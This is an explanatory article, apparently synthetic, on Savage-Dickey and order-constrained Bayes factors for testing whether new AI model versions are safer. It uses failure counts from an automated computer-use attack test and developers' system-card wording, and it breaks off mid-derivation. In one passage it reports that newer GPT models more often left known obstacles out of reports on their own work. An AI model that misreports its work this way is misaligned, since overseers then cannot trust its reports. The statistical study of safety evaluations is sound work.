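# Savage-Dickey Bayes factors for testing whether new AI model versions are safer

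## What it means to say a new model is safer than the last

Companies that build large language models test each new model for unsafe behaviour before they release it. They publish some of the results, usually in a document called a system card, and compare the new model's scores with those of older models. The new model often scores better. Some of these gains are real, while others are so small that a second run of the same test might reverse them. A Bayes factor is a statistical tool for distinguishing the two. It is how many times more probable the observed results are under one hypothesis (say, that the new model is exactly as unsafe as the old one) than under another (that the two differ). The Savage-Dickey ratio, named after the statisticians Leonard Savage and James Dickey, is a shortcut for calculating certain Bayes factors.

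### What a safety test measures

A capability test measures what a model can do, such as solve a maths problem, while a safety test measures how readily it does harm or helps somebody else do it. In its guidance *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reduces safety testing to the question "Given a specific input, did the model do the right thing?" The input may be an open request for help with self-harm, or an innocent question about the dose of a drug, where a bad answer could hurt someone. Anthropic acknowledges in the same guidance that "safer than its predecessor" means that the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built" (evals are evaluations).

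Saying that a new model is safer than the last means less than most readers would assume. The biochemist Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, treats safety tests as experiments and asks what the testers measured in each and which claims the measurement supports. A model that can spot errors planted in a published laboratory protocol may not be able to help someone rescue a failed experiment. For statistical testing, "safer" therefore needs to be defined narrowly, as having a lower failure rate on a given safety test.

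A model's failure rate on a safety test is the probability that the model behaves unsafely on one attempt. An attempt is one run of the model on one test case, and a test case is a single prompt or scenario, which testers may run many times. Testers can't observe the failure rate directly, so they estimate it as the share of attempts in which the model behaved unsafely.

The estimated failure rate can vary between test runs even when the model stays the same. A language model picks each word, or piece of a word, at random from a weighted list of options, so it can refuse a harmful request on one attempt and comply on the next. If a model's true failure rate is five in 2,800, it will fail five times on average in 2,800 independent attempts, but about one such run in eight will have two failures or fewer. A tester who saw five failures in one run and two in the next could report a 60% improvement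 even though the model had not changed.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates this random variation in a model's answers, which it calls prediction noise, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. When two models answer the same questions, the prediction noise in the difference between their scores is typically larger than the data noise. On MATH500, a set of maths problems, it is around twice as large. Asking each question more times reduces prediction noise, but reducing data noise requires more questions.

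Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that small datasets, inconsistent methods and unreliable setups can at times make it impossible to compare attacks and defences fairly. Scores can also depend on the computing resources available during a test. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests capability and not safety, Anthropic found a gap of 6 percentage points between the setups with the most and the least resources.

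### Three Claude models and one attack test

Anthropic's Transparency Hub, a web page that summarizes its safety results, includes an automated attack test in which the model operates a computer by clicking, typing and scrolling on the screen (Anthropic, 2026). The attacker is Shade, an adaptive program from the security firm Gray Swan, and each successful attack counts as a failure. The test has 14 test cases with 200 attempts at each, or 2,800 attempts per model. The figures below are for models without the extra safeguards Anthropic has built for this setting.

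| Version | Release | Failures in 2,800 attempts | Observed failure rate | Usual 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 70 | 2.50% | 1.92% to 3.08% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 5 | 0.18% | 0.02% to 0.33% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 2 | 0.07% | −0.03% to 0.17% |

Anthropic gives the counts of five and two. For Fable 5 it gives only the percentage, but 70 is the only whole number of failures that yields a rate of 2.50% after rounding. The ranges in the last column apply a formula from Anthropic's 2024 advice on reporting scores, but they are not Anthropic's own figures for this test. Each range extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed failure rate. The standard error measures how far a score typically strays from the true value, and for a share p of n attempts it is √(p(1 − p)/n). The lower limit for Fable 5.1 is below zero, which is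 impossible for a failure rate, because the formula relies on a bell-curve approximation that does not hold with only two failures.

The drop from 70 failures for Fable 5 to five for Opus 5 is unlikely to be chance, but the drop from five to two for Fable 5.1 could easily be. Anthropic calls Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 comparable because the difference is "not distinguishable from noise" at such low rates. If these two models have the same failure rate, each of their seven failures was equally likely to come from either one, and a split at least as uneven as five to two would occur 45% of the time. If Fable 5 and Opus 5 had the same failure rate, the probability of a split at least as uneven as 70 to five would be far below one in a trillion. Both calculations treat the attempts as independent, which is doubtful when 200 of them share a test case.

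The series also mixes two product lines. Fable 5.1 is the successor of Fable 5, but Opus 5, which came out between them, belongs to a different line. Some of the gap between Fable 5 and Opus 5 may therefore reflect a difference between the lines rather than progress from June to July. Leaving out a model can also change the answer. Claude Sonnet 5, from a third line, is not in the series and failed 2.25% of the time on the same test. The Fable line alone offers only one comparison, 70 failures against two, and that difference is too large to need a subtle test. The mixed series is a better worked example because it has a very large fall in failures followed by a very small one.

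### Three hypotheses about the series

Write θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃ for the failure rates of Fable 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. Three hypotheses are worth comparing.

- No change: θ₁ = θ₂ = θ₃. All the differences between the counts are sampling noise.
- A fall at every step: θ₁ > θ₂ > θ₃. This is the order-constrained hypothesis, and it is what a reader would gather from an announcement that each new model is the safest yet.
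- One fall, then no change: θ₁ > θ₂ = θ₃. Of the three, this single-fall hypothesis is the closest to Anthropic's own reading of its numbers.

In the unconstrained model, the versions' failure rates can take any values, in any order. The other three models are each compared with this one.

The counts fall at every step, from 70 to 5 to 2, which fits the order-constrained hypothesis. But they are weak evidence that the failure rate also fell at every step, because the last two counts are so close. If Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 shared a failure rate of 3.5 in 2,800, their pooled average, the later model would still show the lower count about four times in ten.

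### Priors, posteriors and Bayes factors

A Bayesian comparison begins with a prior, the probability distribution for an unknown quantity before the data are observed. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data given a particular value of that quantity. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood at each value, then rescaling so that the total probability is one, gives the posterior, the probability distribution after taking the data into account.

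Take a small invented case. A developer knows from long testing that its old version fails 2% of the time. The new version fails once in 200 attempts. Under the no-change hypothesis its failure rate is still 2%, and the probability of exactly one failure is

200 × 0.02 × 0.98¹⁹⁹ ≈ 0.072.

The rival hypothesis is that the rate has changed. We can't calculate the probability of the data under this hypothesis without a prior, which specifies the possible new rates and how probable each one is. Suppose the new rate is 0.5%, 1% or 4%, with a probability of one third each. The likelihoods of one failure in 200 are then about 0.369, 0.271 and 0.002. Their average, 0.214, is the probability of the data under the rival hypothesis. If the rate did change, the posterior probabilities are 57% for a rate of 0.5%, 42% for 1% and less than half a percent for 4%.

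The Bayes factor is the ratio of the two overall probabilities, 0.214 / 0.072, or about 3.0 in favour of a change. This is B₁₀, the factor for the rival hypothesis over no change. Its inverse, B₀₁, is the factor for no change over the rival, about 0.34. The same notation applies when the rival is the unconstrained model.

The 4% option fits the data badly, which lowers the average considerably. A developer who had ruled out a worsening in advance and split the prior between 0.5% and 1% would have got a Bayes factor of about 4.5 from the same single failure.

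A Bayes factor is not the probability that the new version is safer. To get from one to the other takes the prior odds, meaning how much more probable one hypothesis was than the other before the test:

posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds.

For a reader who starts with even odds, a Bayes factor of 3.0 in favor of a change makes a change three times as probable as no change, or 75% against 25%. A reader who initially thought no change was four times as likely would end at about 43% for a change. The main reason to report the Bayes factor separately is that these readers can agree on what the data contributed even though they reach different conclusions.

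Statisticians often describe Bayes factors in words. On the scale of Harold Jeffreys, the British geophysicist who pioneered such tests, a Bayes factor between 1 and about 3.2 is "barely worth mentioning", from there to 10 is "substantial", to about 32 "strong", to 100 "very strong", and above 100 "decisive". These labels are conventions, and the cut-offs are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale (3.2 is roughly the square root of 10). A coarser scale in wide use labels everything from 10 to 100 "strong", so a factor of 50 is "very strong" on Jeffreys's scale but only "strong" on the other. In the invented case, a result labelled "barely worth mentioning" moved a reader who started at 50% to 75%. Whether that is enough depends on the consequences of the decision, which these scales do not take into account.

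### How developers report comparisons now

Developers mostly describe version comparisons with confidence intervals (the plus-or-minus ranges in the table above), statements about statistical significance, and phrases based on either. For example, Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 0.33% of legitimate questions about elections, while Haiku 4.5 refused none. Anthropic describes the difference as "within the margin of error". The test had 300 legitimate questions, so the difference is a single refusal.

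OpenAI defines its vocabulary more explicitly. In *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August update, "comparably" means "no statistically significant difference". OpenAI applies the same rule when results get worse. Its GPT-5.6 Sol model did worse than its predecessor on gore and on disallowed sexual content, and showed a statistically significant regression on self-harm in simulated conversations, though OpenAI says it saw no such regression in experiments with real users. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, gives 95% confidence intervals for a set of jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to get around a model's training to refuse. For a drop on hateful content in image tests, OpenAI says only that it is not statistically significant. OpenAI also warns that scores from earlier system cards are generally not comparable with the new ones, because policies, graders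 and datasets change.

The main comparison in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, is again made in words. According to the summary of the card's overview in the blogger Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the two new models "performed similarly" to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but more often left known obstacles out of reports on their own work. Mowshowitz is not reassured, and expects such tests to become more misleading as models improve, so that equal scores would mean alignment had worsened.

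A more basic difficulty is that words like "comparable" and "similar", when they stand for a lack of statistical significance, cover two quite different situations. If an old version fails one attempt in ten and a new version none in ten, the difference is not significant, and the testers have learned next to nothing. If the old version fails 501 attempts in 10,000 and the new version 500, the difference is again not significant, but the testers have learned that the two failure rates are very close. Bayes factors distinguish these cases. If every failure rate from 0 to 100% is equally probable in advance, B₀₁, the Bayes factor in favor of equal failure rates, is about 2.9 for the small test and about 130 for the large one, though another prior would give other numbers, sometimes very different ones. Five failures for Opus 5 against two for Fable 5.1 might be evidence that nothing changed,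 or just too little evidence of anything, and "not distinguishable from noise" fits both.

No developer or outside evaluator appears to have published a Savage-Dickey test of whether one AI version is safer than another. Any Bayes factor for the Claude series is therefore a new calculation from Anthropic's published counts, and Anthropic has not endorsed one.

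## The Savage-Dickey ratio for comparing two versions

The Savage-Dickey ratio is a quick way to compute B₀₁, the Bayes factor for no change. Opus 5, which had five failures in 2,800 attempts, and Fable 5.1, which had two in 2,800, are a good first example.

The Savage-Dickey ratio applies when one hypothesis is a special case of a wider model. Here the wider, unconstrained model allows the failure rates of Opus 5 (θ₂) and Fable 5.1 (θ₃) to differ, and the hypothesis of no change sets θ₂ − θ₃ to zero. B₀₁ is the posterior density of this difference at zero divided by its prior density at zero, both taken from the unconstrained model. A ratio above one means the data have made a difference of zero more plausible.

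Wagenmakers, Lodewyckx and colleagues (2010) introduce the method in *Bayesian hypothesis testing for psychologists* by testing whether someone who answers nine of ten true/false questions correctly was guessing. In the wider model, every probability of a correct answer from 0 to 1 is equally plausible in advance, so the prior density is 1 everywhere, including at 0.5, the value for guessing. After nine correct answers, the posterior density at 0.5 is 0.107. Dividing by the prior density gives a B₀₁ of 0.107, so the data are about 9.3 times more probable if the person was not guessing. The longer calculation, which averages the likelihood over the prior, gives the same answer. Wagenmakers and colleagues trace the result to a 1970 paper by Dickey and Lientz, who credited it to Savage.

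### The derivation and its condition

Write y for the data and δ for the difference θ₂ − θ₃. The test also involves a nuisance parameter ψ, a quantity that both hypotheses need but that the test is not about. When δ is zero, ψ is the failure rate that the two versions share. Let π₀ stand for the prior under no change and π₁ for densities in the unconstrained model. The derivation, which follows StatProofBook's *Savage-Dickey density ratio for computing Bayes factors*, begins with the definition of the Bayes factor:

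B₀₁ = p(y | no change) / p(y | unconstrained).

The numerator is the likelihood averaged over the prior for the shared rate:

p(y | no change) = ∫ p(y | δ = 0, ψ) π₀(ψ) dψ.

Now suppose that this prior equals the one the unconstrained model implies for ψ once δ is zero:

π₀(ψ) = π₁(ψ | δ = 0).

The integral is then just the probability of the data in the unconstrained model when δ is zero. Bayes' theorem turns that probability into

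p(y | δ = 0) = π₁(δ = 0 | y) × p(y | unconstrained) / π₁(δ = 0).

Dividing by p(y | unconstrained) leaves the Savage-Dickey ratio:

B₀₁ = π₁(δ = 0 | y) / π₁(δ = 0).

The ratio is useful because p(y | unconstrained), which is often hard to compute, cancels out, leaving only a posterior and a prior for one quantity.

The supposition about π₀ is Dickey's 1971 condition. Wagenmakers and colleagues consider it reasonable because the unconstrained model becomes the no-change hypothesis as δ shrinks to zero. *A Generalization of the Savage-Dickey Density Ratio* (2020) treats it as a drawback accepted in exchange for an easy computation, since the tester no longer chooses the prior under no change. That drawback turns out to be large for the two Claude models.

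### Opus 5 against Fable 5.1

The calculation needs a prior for each failure rate θ. The beta distribution is a common choice for a probability. Beta(a, b) has a density proportional to θᵃ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹ and a mean of a/(a + b). It is convenient because, after k failures in n independent attempts, a Beta(a, b) prior becomes a Beta(a + k, b + n − k) posterior.

We give each version's failure rate an independent Beta(1, 99) prior, which has a mean of 1% and a median of about 0.7%. A tester who started with every failure rate equally plausible and then saw 98 attempts without a failure would arrive at this distribution. It is a fair starting point for a model that its developer has already trained to resist attacks, though other priors are defensible and give different answers.

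The difference between the rates is zero whenever both take the same value θ. Its prior density at zero is therefore the product of the two densities at θ, added up over all θ:

∫ [99(1 − θ)⁹⁸]² dθ = 99²/197 ≈ 49.75.

The posteriors are Beta(6, 2894) for Opus 5 and Beta(3, 2897) for Fable 5.1, and the same integral of their product gives about 237.8. The Savage-Dickey ratio is 237.8 / 49.75, or about 4.8 in favor of no change.

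These densities are so large because a density is a probability per unit of length, and one unit here is the distance from a failure rate of 0 to a failure rate of 100%. The probability that the two rates lie within a hundredth of a percentage point of each other was about 1.0% before the test and is about 4.8% after it.

A closer look at the condition shows that we cannot conclude that a reader who began with even odds should now put the probability of no change at 83%, or that the evidence is "substantial" on Jeffreys's scale.

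### The prior implied for the shared rate

If the difference is zero, the unconstrained model implies a distribution for the failure rate ψ that the two versions share. Its density is proportional to the product of the two priors at ψ, (1 − ψ)⁹⁸ × (1 − ψ)⁹⁸, or (1 − ψ)¹⁹⁶. This is a Beta(1, 197) distribution, with a mean of about 0.5%. A tester who expects each version to fail 1% of the time and uses the plain ratio therefore implicitly assumes that two equally safe versions would fail only about half as often.

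The difference between the two priors matters because the observed failure rate is low. The two versions together failed seven times in 5,600 attempts, or 0.125%. At that rate the density of Beta(1, 197) is about 154, against 88 for Beta(1, 99). The ratio therefore favors the no-change hypothesis more than the tester intended, because the prior under that hypothesis puts more weight on low rates than the tester meant it to.

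Wagenmakers and colleagues did not have this problem when they tested whether two proportions were equal, because they gave each proportion a uniform prior. A flat density multiplied by itself is still flat, so the condition holds exactly, though it fails with nearly any other pair of priors.

Giving the two versions independent priors does not help. In the Stan forum thread *Savage-Dickey method to test null (or other point hypotheses)*, a user of brms, a package for Bayesian regression, asks whether its version of the ratio is safe, and a reply says it is fine with independent priors. That is right if the tested parameter is independent of the nuisance parameter. Here θ₂ and θ₃ are independent of each other, but their difference (the tested parameter) is not independent of their shared level (the nuisance parameter), because two low rates can't be far apart.

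Verdinelli and Wasserman published a correction in 1995 that lets the tester choose the prior under no change. In the integral for p(y | no change), replace π₀(ψ) with π₁(ψ | δ = 0) multiplied by the ratio π₀(ψ) / π₁(ψ | δ = 0). The derivation then goes through as before, except that this ratio stays behind as a weight on each value of ψ. The result is

B₀₁ = [π₁(δ = 0 | y) / π₁(δ = 0)] × E[π₀(ψ) / π₁(ψ | δ = 0)],

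where E is an average over the posterior for ψ in the unconstrained model, given that δ is zero.

For the Claude pair, that posterior is Beta(8, 5790), which is Beta(1, 197) updated with seven failures in 5,600 attempts. The weight (99/197)(1 − ψ)⁻⁹⁸ restores Beta(1, 99) as the prior for the shared rate. Its average over the posterior is about 0.58, which lowers B₀₁ from 4.8 to about 2.8. Computing the probability of the data under each hypothesis directly, which is easy with beta priors, also gives 2.8.

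So the counts favor no change, but only weakly. Starting from even odds, the probability of no change rises to 73%, and the evidence drops to "barely worth mentioning" on Jeffreys's scale. Seven failures could not have provided much stronger evidence. A four-to-three split, the most even possible, would have given a B₀₁ of about 4.6. A six-to-one split would have given 0.92, which is almost no evidence either way. Only a seven-to-zero split would have noticeably favored a change, by a factor of about 7.7.

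### The same test on the log-odds scale

Statisticians often compare probabilities through their log-odds, the logarithm of θ/(1 − θ). On this scale, a fall from 0.2% to 0.1% is about as large as a fall from 2% to 1%, because both halve the risk. Two failure rates are equal exactly when their log-odds are equal, so testing for a log-odds difference of zero tests the same hypothesis. The test can use the same data and the same two Beta(1, 99) priors.

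The plain Savage-Dickey ratio nevertheless changes. The density of the log-odds difference at zero is about 0.249 before the data and 0.328 after, which gives a B₀₁ of only 1.3. The implied prior for the shared rate also changes, to Beta(2, 198).

| Scale of the difference | Prior implied for the shared rate | Plain ratio | Correction to Beta(1, 99) | Corrected B₀₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rates | Beta(1, 197) | 4.78 | × 0.58 | 2.75 |
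| Log-odds | Beta(2, 198) | 1.32 | × 2.09 | 2.75 |

Beta(2, 198) has a mean of 1%, the same as Beta(1, 99), but its density falls to zero as the rate approaches zero. At the observed rate of 0.125%, its density is about 38, less than half that of Beta(1, 99). This is why the evidence for no change looks so much weaker on this scale.

The same hypothesis, priors and data can lead to two answers because there is more than one way to take the unconstrained model and suppose that the two rates are equal. Exact equality has probability zero in that model, so the usual formula for a conditional probability would divide by zero. One way around this is to suppose that the rates are nearly equal and then tighten the tolerance, but the result depends on how the tolerance is defined. If the rates may differ by up to a hundredth of a percentage point, the allowed gap is the same whether the rates are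 high or low. If the log-odds may differ by up to 0.1, the rates can be about a hundredth of a percentage point apart when they are near 0.1%, and ten times as far apart when they are near 1%. The log-odds tolerance therefore admits relatively more pairs with high rates, however far one tightens it. In the limit, the two procedures leave different distributions for the shared rate.

Mathematicians call this the Borel-Kolmogorov paradox. *A note on conditional densities, Bayes' rule, and recent criticisms* (Yan, Mills and colleagues, 2026) explains that different sequences of shrinking events can have different limits, and that an event of probability zero, by itself, gives no reason to prefer one sequence. Conditioning on a named variable removes the ambiguity, because the variable supplies a natural sequence of small intervals around its observed value. The paper responds to Mosegaard and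 Curtis, who argued in 2024 that such examples show Bayesian inference to be inconsistent. One of the disputed examples conditions on two unknown quantities being equal, just as the no-change hypothesis does. Yan and colleagues reply that this example can't discredit the rules of Bayesian inference because it breaks them.

Their remedy shows that a Savage-Dickey test has to specify the variable it conditions on. Conditioning on the difference in failure rates and conditioning on the difference in log-odds are both well defined, but neither difference is a function of the other. Rescaling one of them, say from proportions to percentage points, does not change the ratio, because the scale factor cancels between posterior and prior. A tester who reports a plain Savage-Dickey ratio without naming the variable has not fully specified the hypothesis.

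Marin and Robert (2009), in *On resolving the Savage-Dickey paradox*, raise a more radical objection. Changing a density at a single point doesn't change any probability. The tested value is a single point, fixed before the data arrive, so the conditional prior there can be anything, and Dickey's condition, they argue, is "mathematically void". They illustrate this by setting the prior and posterior densities at the tested value to 100. The ratio is then 1 whatever the data, though no probability has changed. On their account, the ratio equals the Bayes factor only for versions of the densities that satisfy Bayes' theorem at the tested value.

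This objection is less serious for a practical test than it sounds. Requiring the densities to be continuous rules out values like the arbitrary 100, and the beta calculations above use continuous densities throughout. But continuity can't determine whether to use failure rates or log-odds, because the densities on both scales are continuous. Marin and Robert more usefully point out that the Bayes factor, as a ratio of two probabilities of the data, is uniquely defined once the tester has stated both priors. The table illustrates this, since the two scales agree when the prior for the shared rate is Beta(1, 99). *A Generalized Savage-Dickey Ratio* (Cameron, 2013) later built on their work to extend the ratio to models that have no ordinary density.

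Heck (2019), in *A caveat on the Savage-Dickey density ratio*, describes how researchers mistakenly use the plain ratio when its condition fails. In regression, where several variables jointly predict an outcome, psychologists often use a default prior called the Jeffreys-Zellner-Siow prior. It ties the coefficients together, so fixing one at zero changes the distribution of the others, which violates the condition. Heck cites a 2018 paper by Boehm and colleagues that proposed the plain ratio as a general method for such regressions without checking the conditional prior. The remaining coefficients should follow a multivariate Cauchy distribution, which has very heavy tails, but the plain ratio uses a multivariate t distribution with more degrees of freedom and so thinner tails. Heck recommends the generalized ratio instead.

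Another solution is to build the unconstrained model so that the condition holds from the start. Arena and Marsman (2026), in *Bayesian Inference for Discrete Markov Random Fields Through Coordinate Rescaling*, use the ratio to test for links in networks of psychological symptoms. They give each parameter an independent prior, so fixing one parameter at zero doesn't change the priors on the others. For two model versions, a tester could put independent priors on the average log-odds and on the difference in log-odds. But the two failure rates are then no longer independent in the prior, and the Bayes factor may be quite different. According to *A Puzzle of Proportions* (2021), two popular Bayesian tests of proportions can lead to dramatically different conclusions.

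The figure of 2.8 is right if "no change" means that the two versions have exactly the same failure rate, and if the tester's prior for that shared rate is the same as their prior for any single version's rate. Some testers will treat exact equality as a convenient stand-in for "too close to matter", and for them the choice of scale matters. Someone who cares about differences in percentage points has a case for 4.8, while someone who cares about proportional differences has a case for 1.3. None of the three figures is strong evidence.

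### Whether the newer version is better

B₀₁ compares no change with a change in either direction, so it doesn't show which version is safer if they differ. In the unconstrained model, the posterior probability that Fable 5.1 has the lower failure rate is about 0.86, up from 0.5 before the test, when the prior treated the versions alike. This probability is the same whether we compare failure rates or log-odds, because the version with the lower failure rate also has the lower log-odds. The event also has positive probability, so the problems with conditioning don't arise.

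An 86% probability of improvement may seem to conflict with evidence for no change. It does not, because the 86% takes for granted that the rates differ: the unconstrained model gives exact equality no probability at all. A reader who starts with even odds between no change and the unconstrained model, and uses the corrected B₀₁ of 2.8, ends up with these probabilities:

- 73% that the two versions have the same failure rate
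- 23% that Fable 5.1 is safer
- 4% that Opus 5 is safer

Fable 5.1 is about six times as likely as Opus 5 to be the safer model, but the most probable possibility is that neither is safer. An announcement that quoted only the 86% would mislead most readers.

Data can give only modest evidence that two groups differ, yet leave little doubt about which has the lower rate if they do. In a survey that Wagenmakers and colleagues reanalysed, 424 of 777 adolescents who had pledged to remain virgins until marriage reported using a condom when they first had sex, against 5,416 of 9,072 who had made no pledge (54.6% against 59.7%). A conventional test gives a p-value of 0.006, and if the rates differ, the posterior probability that the rate was lower among pledgers is about 99.7%. The Bayes factor against equal rates is only 2.2, because the unconstrained model spreads its prior over differences as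 large as 100 percentage points, and most of those predict the data very badly.

### Estimating the density from samples

A tester can compute the ratio without simulation for two counts with beta priors, but not for more realistic models, such as those in which some test cases are harder than others. For these, the tester draws thousands of samples from the posterior, usually with Markov chain Monte Carlo, and uses them to estimate the density at zero.

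When the versions are close, nearly any method estimates the ratio well. For Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, zero is only about one standard deviation from the posterior mean of the difference. Out of 10,000 independent samples, about 480 would fall within a hundredth of a percentage point of zero, enough to estimate the density there to within about 5%. A bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation gives a density of 234, close to the exact 238. Wagenmakers and colleagues also came close with the survey data, estimating B₀₁ as 0.47 from nearly 300,000 samples when the exact value was 0.45.

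The density at zero is harder to estimate from samples when comparing Fable 5, with 70 failures, and Opus 5, with five. With the same priors, zero is about 7.5 standard deviations from the mean of the difference, and the posterior density there is about 5 × 10⁻¹³. Fewer than one sample in a trillion would land at or below zero, so any practical run would have no samples near zero, and the estimate would depend entirely on how the method extends the curve into that empty region. A bell curve gives a density about 180 times too high because the true posterior falls faster on that side.

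The error exaggerates the support for no change by a factor of 180. This doesn't affect the conclusion here, because the exact Bayes factor, after correcting the prior for the shared rate, is about 60 trillion in favor of a difference. The error would matter more if the tester then multiplied or compared such factors.

Morey, Rouder and colleagues (2011), in *Using MCMC chain outputs to efficiently estimate Bayes factors*, measured errors of this kind on a simple test of whether an average differs from zero, for which they could calculate the Bayes factor very accurately. They varied the strength of the effect and the number of observations. One method they tried, which Wagenmakers and colleagues had recommended, was logspline estimation, which fits a flexible curve to the logarithm of the density. The more the data favored a difference, the more logspline estimation overstated the case for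 no difference. The error could exceed a factor of 10,000 with 100 samples and could still reach a factor of 1,000 with 10,000 samples, with no warning to the user.

Morey and colleagues advocate an older method that makes better use of each sample. It calculates the exact density at zero given each sampled value of the other parameters, then averages the results, instead of counting how many samples fall near zero. For the Claude pair, a tester would draw a failure rate for Fable 5.1 from its posterior, calculate Opus 5's posterior density at that rate, and repeat. The average converges on 238. In simulations by Morey and colleagues, 100 samples used this way were nearly as good as 10,000 fitted with a bell curve.

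Even so, the method needs care when the two versions' posteriors are very far apart. For Fable 5 and Opus 5, the average depends on shared rates near 1.3%, which lie between the two posteriors, where samples from either one hardly ever fall. Exact formulas or numerical integration are safer in such cases.

Testing several versions together is also harder, because few samples fall close to zero on every difference at once. If one sample in 100 falls close enough to zero on one difference, only about one in 10,000 will do so on two independent differences, and one in a million on three. *Savage-Dickey density ratio estimation with normalizing flows for Bayesian model comparison* (2025) replaces the usual histogram with a normalizing flow, a neural network that learns to transform a simple distribution into the posterior. A flow's total probability is always one, whereas a histogram becomes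 difficult to normalize beyond a few dimensions. But a flow is also fitted to samples, so it can't be relied on where there are none.

The ratio can also be wrong because the posterior itself is wrong, even if its density is estimated accurately. Arena and Marsman note that the ratio depends on the posterior only through its height at zero, which makes it sensitive to the posterior's width. A posterior that is too narrow overstates the evidence for no difference when its peak is near zero, and understates it when the peak is further away. Simplified likelihoods had this effect in their networks. Treating 200 attempts at one test case as independent could have the same effect on the Claude comparison.

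## Order constraints for testing a steady improvement over several versions

The order-constrained hypothesis is that θ falls at every step (θ₁ > θ₂ > θ₃). Because it contains no exact equality, a tester can compute its Bayes factor just by counting the samples that satisfy it, which is easier than computing the Bayes factor for no change between two versions.

### Counting the samples that obey the order

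The method comes from Klugkist, Kato and Hoijtink (2005), in *Bayesian model selection using encompassing priors*. They call the unconstrained model the "encompassing" model. The tester draws many sets of failure rates from the unconstrained model's prior and finds the share that obey the order, then does the same with its posterior. The Bayes factor for the order-constrained hypothesis against the unconstrained model is the posterior share divided by the prior share.

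Suppose Fable 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 each have the Beta(1, 99) prior used earlier for the last two. Three failure rates have six possible orders, and identical priors make all six equally likely, so the prior share is 1/6. After 70, 5 and 2 failures in 2,800 attempts each, the posteriors are Beta(71, 2829), Beta(6, 2894) and Beta(3, 2897). About 85.6% of samples from them satisfy θ₁ > θ₂ > θ₃. The Bayes factor is 0.856 divided by 1/6, or about 5.1.

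The proof takes two lines. Let O be the event that the failure rates obey the order. In the unconstrained model, Bayes' theorem gives

P(O | y) = P(y | O) × P(O) / P(y),

and rearranging gives

P(y | O) / P(y) = P(O | y) / P(O).

The left side is the Bayes factor, provided that the prior under the order-constrained hypothesis is the unconstrained prior with the part that breaks the order removed and the rest rescaled to total one. This resembles Dickey's condition but causes much less trouble, because an ordering has positive probability. Klugkist and colleagues use a slightly longer derivation, in which they write the probability of the data under each model in terms of a single set of failure rates that satisfies the order. The likelihoods at those rates are identical under both models, so they cancel. StatProofBook's *Encompassing prior method for computing Bayes factors* gives that derivation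 step by step.

The same rule covers an upper limit on a single failure rate. *Testing Order Constraints* (Heck, Wagenmakers and Morey, 2014) applies it to the hypothesis that a probability is no greater than some value z. A developer who had promised a failure rate below 1%, for example, could use it to test that claim.

Wetzels, Grasman and Wagenmakers (2010), in *An encompassing prior generalization of the Savage-Dickey density ratio*, showed that the density ratio is a limiting case of this counting method. For Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, the two failure rates were within a hundredth of a percentage point of each other in 1.0% of prior samples and 4.8% of posterior samples. Dividing the second share by the first already gives the Savage-Dickey ratio of 4.8. As the allowed difference narrows towards zero, both shares shrink towards zero, but their ratio approaches the posterior density at zero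 divided by the prior density at zero. Wetzels and colleagues warn that testing exact equalities introduces the Borel-Kolmogorov paradox.

### A ceiling set by the number of versions

A posterior share can't exceed one, so the Bayes factor can't exceed one divided by the prior share. If k versions have independent, identical priors, each of their k! possible orders has a prior share of 1/k!. Klugkist and colleagues point out that this holds whatever the common prior is. The Bayes factor for an order against the unconstrained model therefore can't exceed k!, which is 2 for two versions, 6 for three, 24 for four and 120 for five.

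On Jeffreys's scale, "strong" evidence starts at a Bayes factor of 10. A series of three versions can never reach that against the unconstrained model, even with a million attempts per version and a huge fall at every step. The unconstrained model includes the predicted order among its six possibilities, so it can't be badly wrong when that order is correct. The order-constrained hypothesis gains only from ruling out the other five orders in advance, which limits the Bayes factor to 6. The Claude series, at 5.1, is close to that limit.

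Long series have the opposite problem, because the Bayes factor can strongly favor a fall at every step even when the data show no difference at one of them. If five versions show three unmistakable falls and then identical results for the last two, half the posterior samples obey the full order. The Bayes factor is then 60, which counts as "very strong" evidence for the full order.

The ceiling changes if the versions have different priors. Suppose a tester expects the failure rate to halve with each release and uses Beta(1, 99), Beta(1, 198) and Beta(1, 396). These priors already favor steady improvement, so the order θ₁ > θ₂ > θ₃ has a prior probability of 8/21, or 38%, and the ceiling drops to about 2.6. In the regression examples in *Prior Probabilities for Constrained Hypotheses* (Mulder, 2026), the ceilings are about 10 and 11 for the hypothesis that two effects are positive and the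 first is larger.

### Hypotheses that mix an equality with an ordering

Counting samples can't directly test the single-fall hypothesis, θ₁ > θ₂ = θ₃. Heck and Davis-Stober (2018) explain in *Multinomial Models with Linear Inequality Constraints* that samples from a continuous distribution satisfy an exact equality with probability zero, so the shares of prior and posterior samples that fit the hypothesis would both be zero. A tester could instead count samples in which θ₂ and θ₃ are nearly equal. But Klugkist and colleagues caution that the evidence for a near-equality keeps growing as the prior becomes vaguer, unlike the evidence for an ordering.

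*A Generalization of the Savage-Dickey Density Ratio*, by Mulder, Wagenmakers and Marsman, gives a formula for hypotheses that combine equality and order constraints. One of its examples is Mendel's theory of inheritance in peas, which predicts that round yellow peas are the most common, wrinkled yellow and round green peas are equally common, and wrinkled green peas are the rarest.

For the Claude series, write δ for θ₂ − θ₃ and ψ for the failure rate that Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 share when δ is zero. The Bayes factor for one fall and then no change, against the unconstrained model, is

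B = [π₁(δ = 0 | y) / π₁(δ = 0)] × [1 / P₀(θ₁ > ψ)] × E[w × 1(θ₁ > ψ)].

The first factor is the plain Savage-Dickey ratio for the equality, 4.78.

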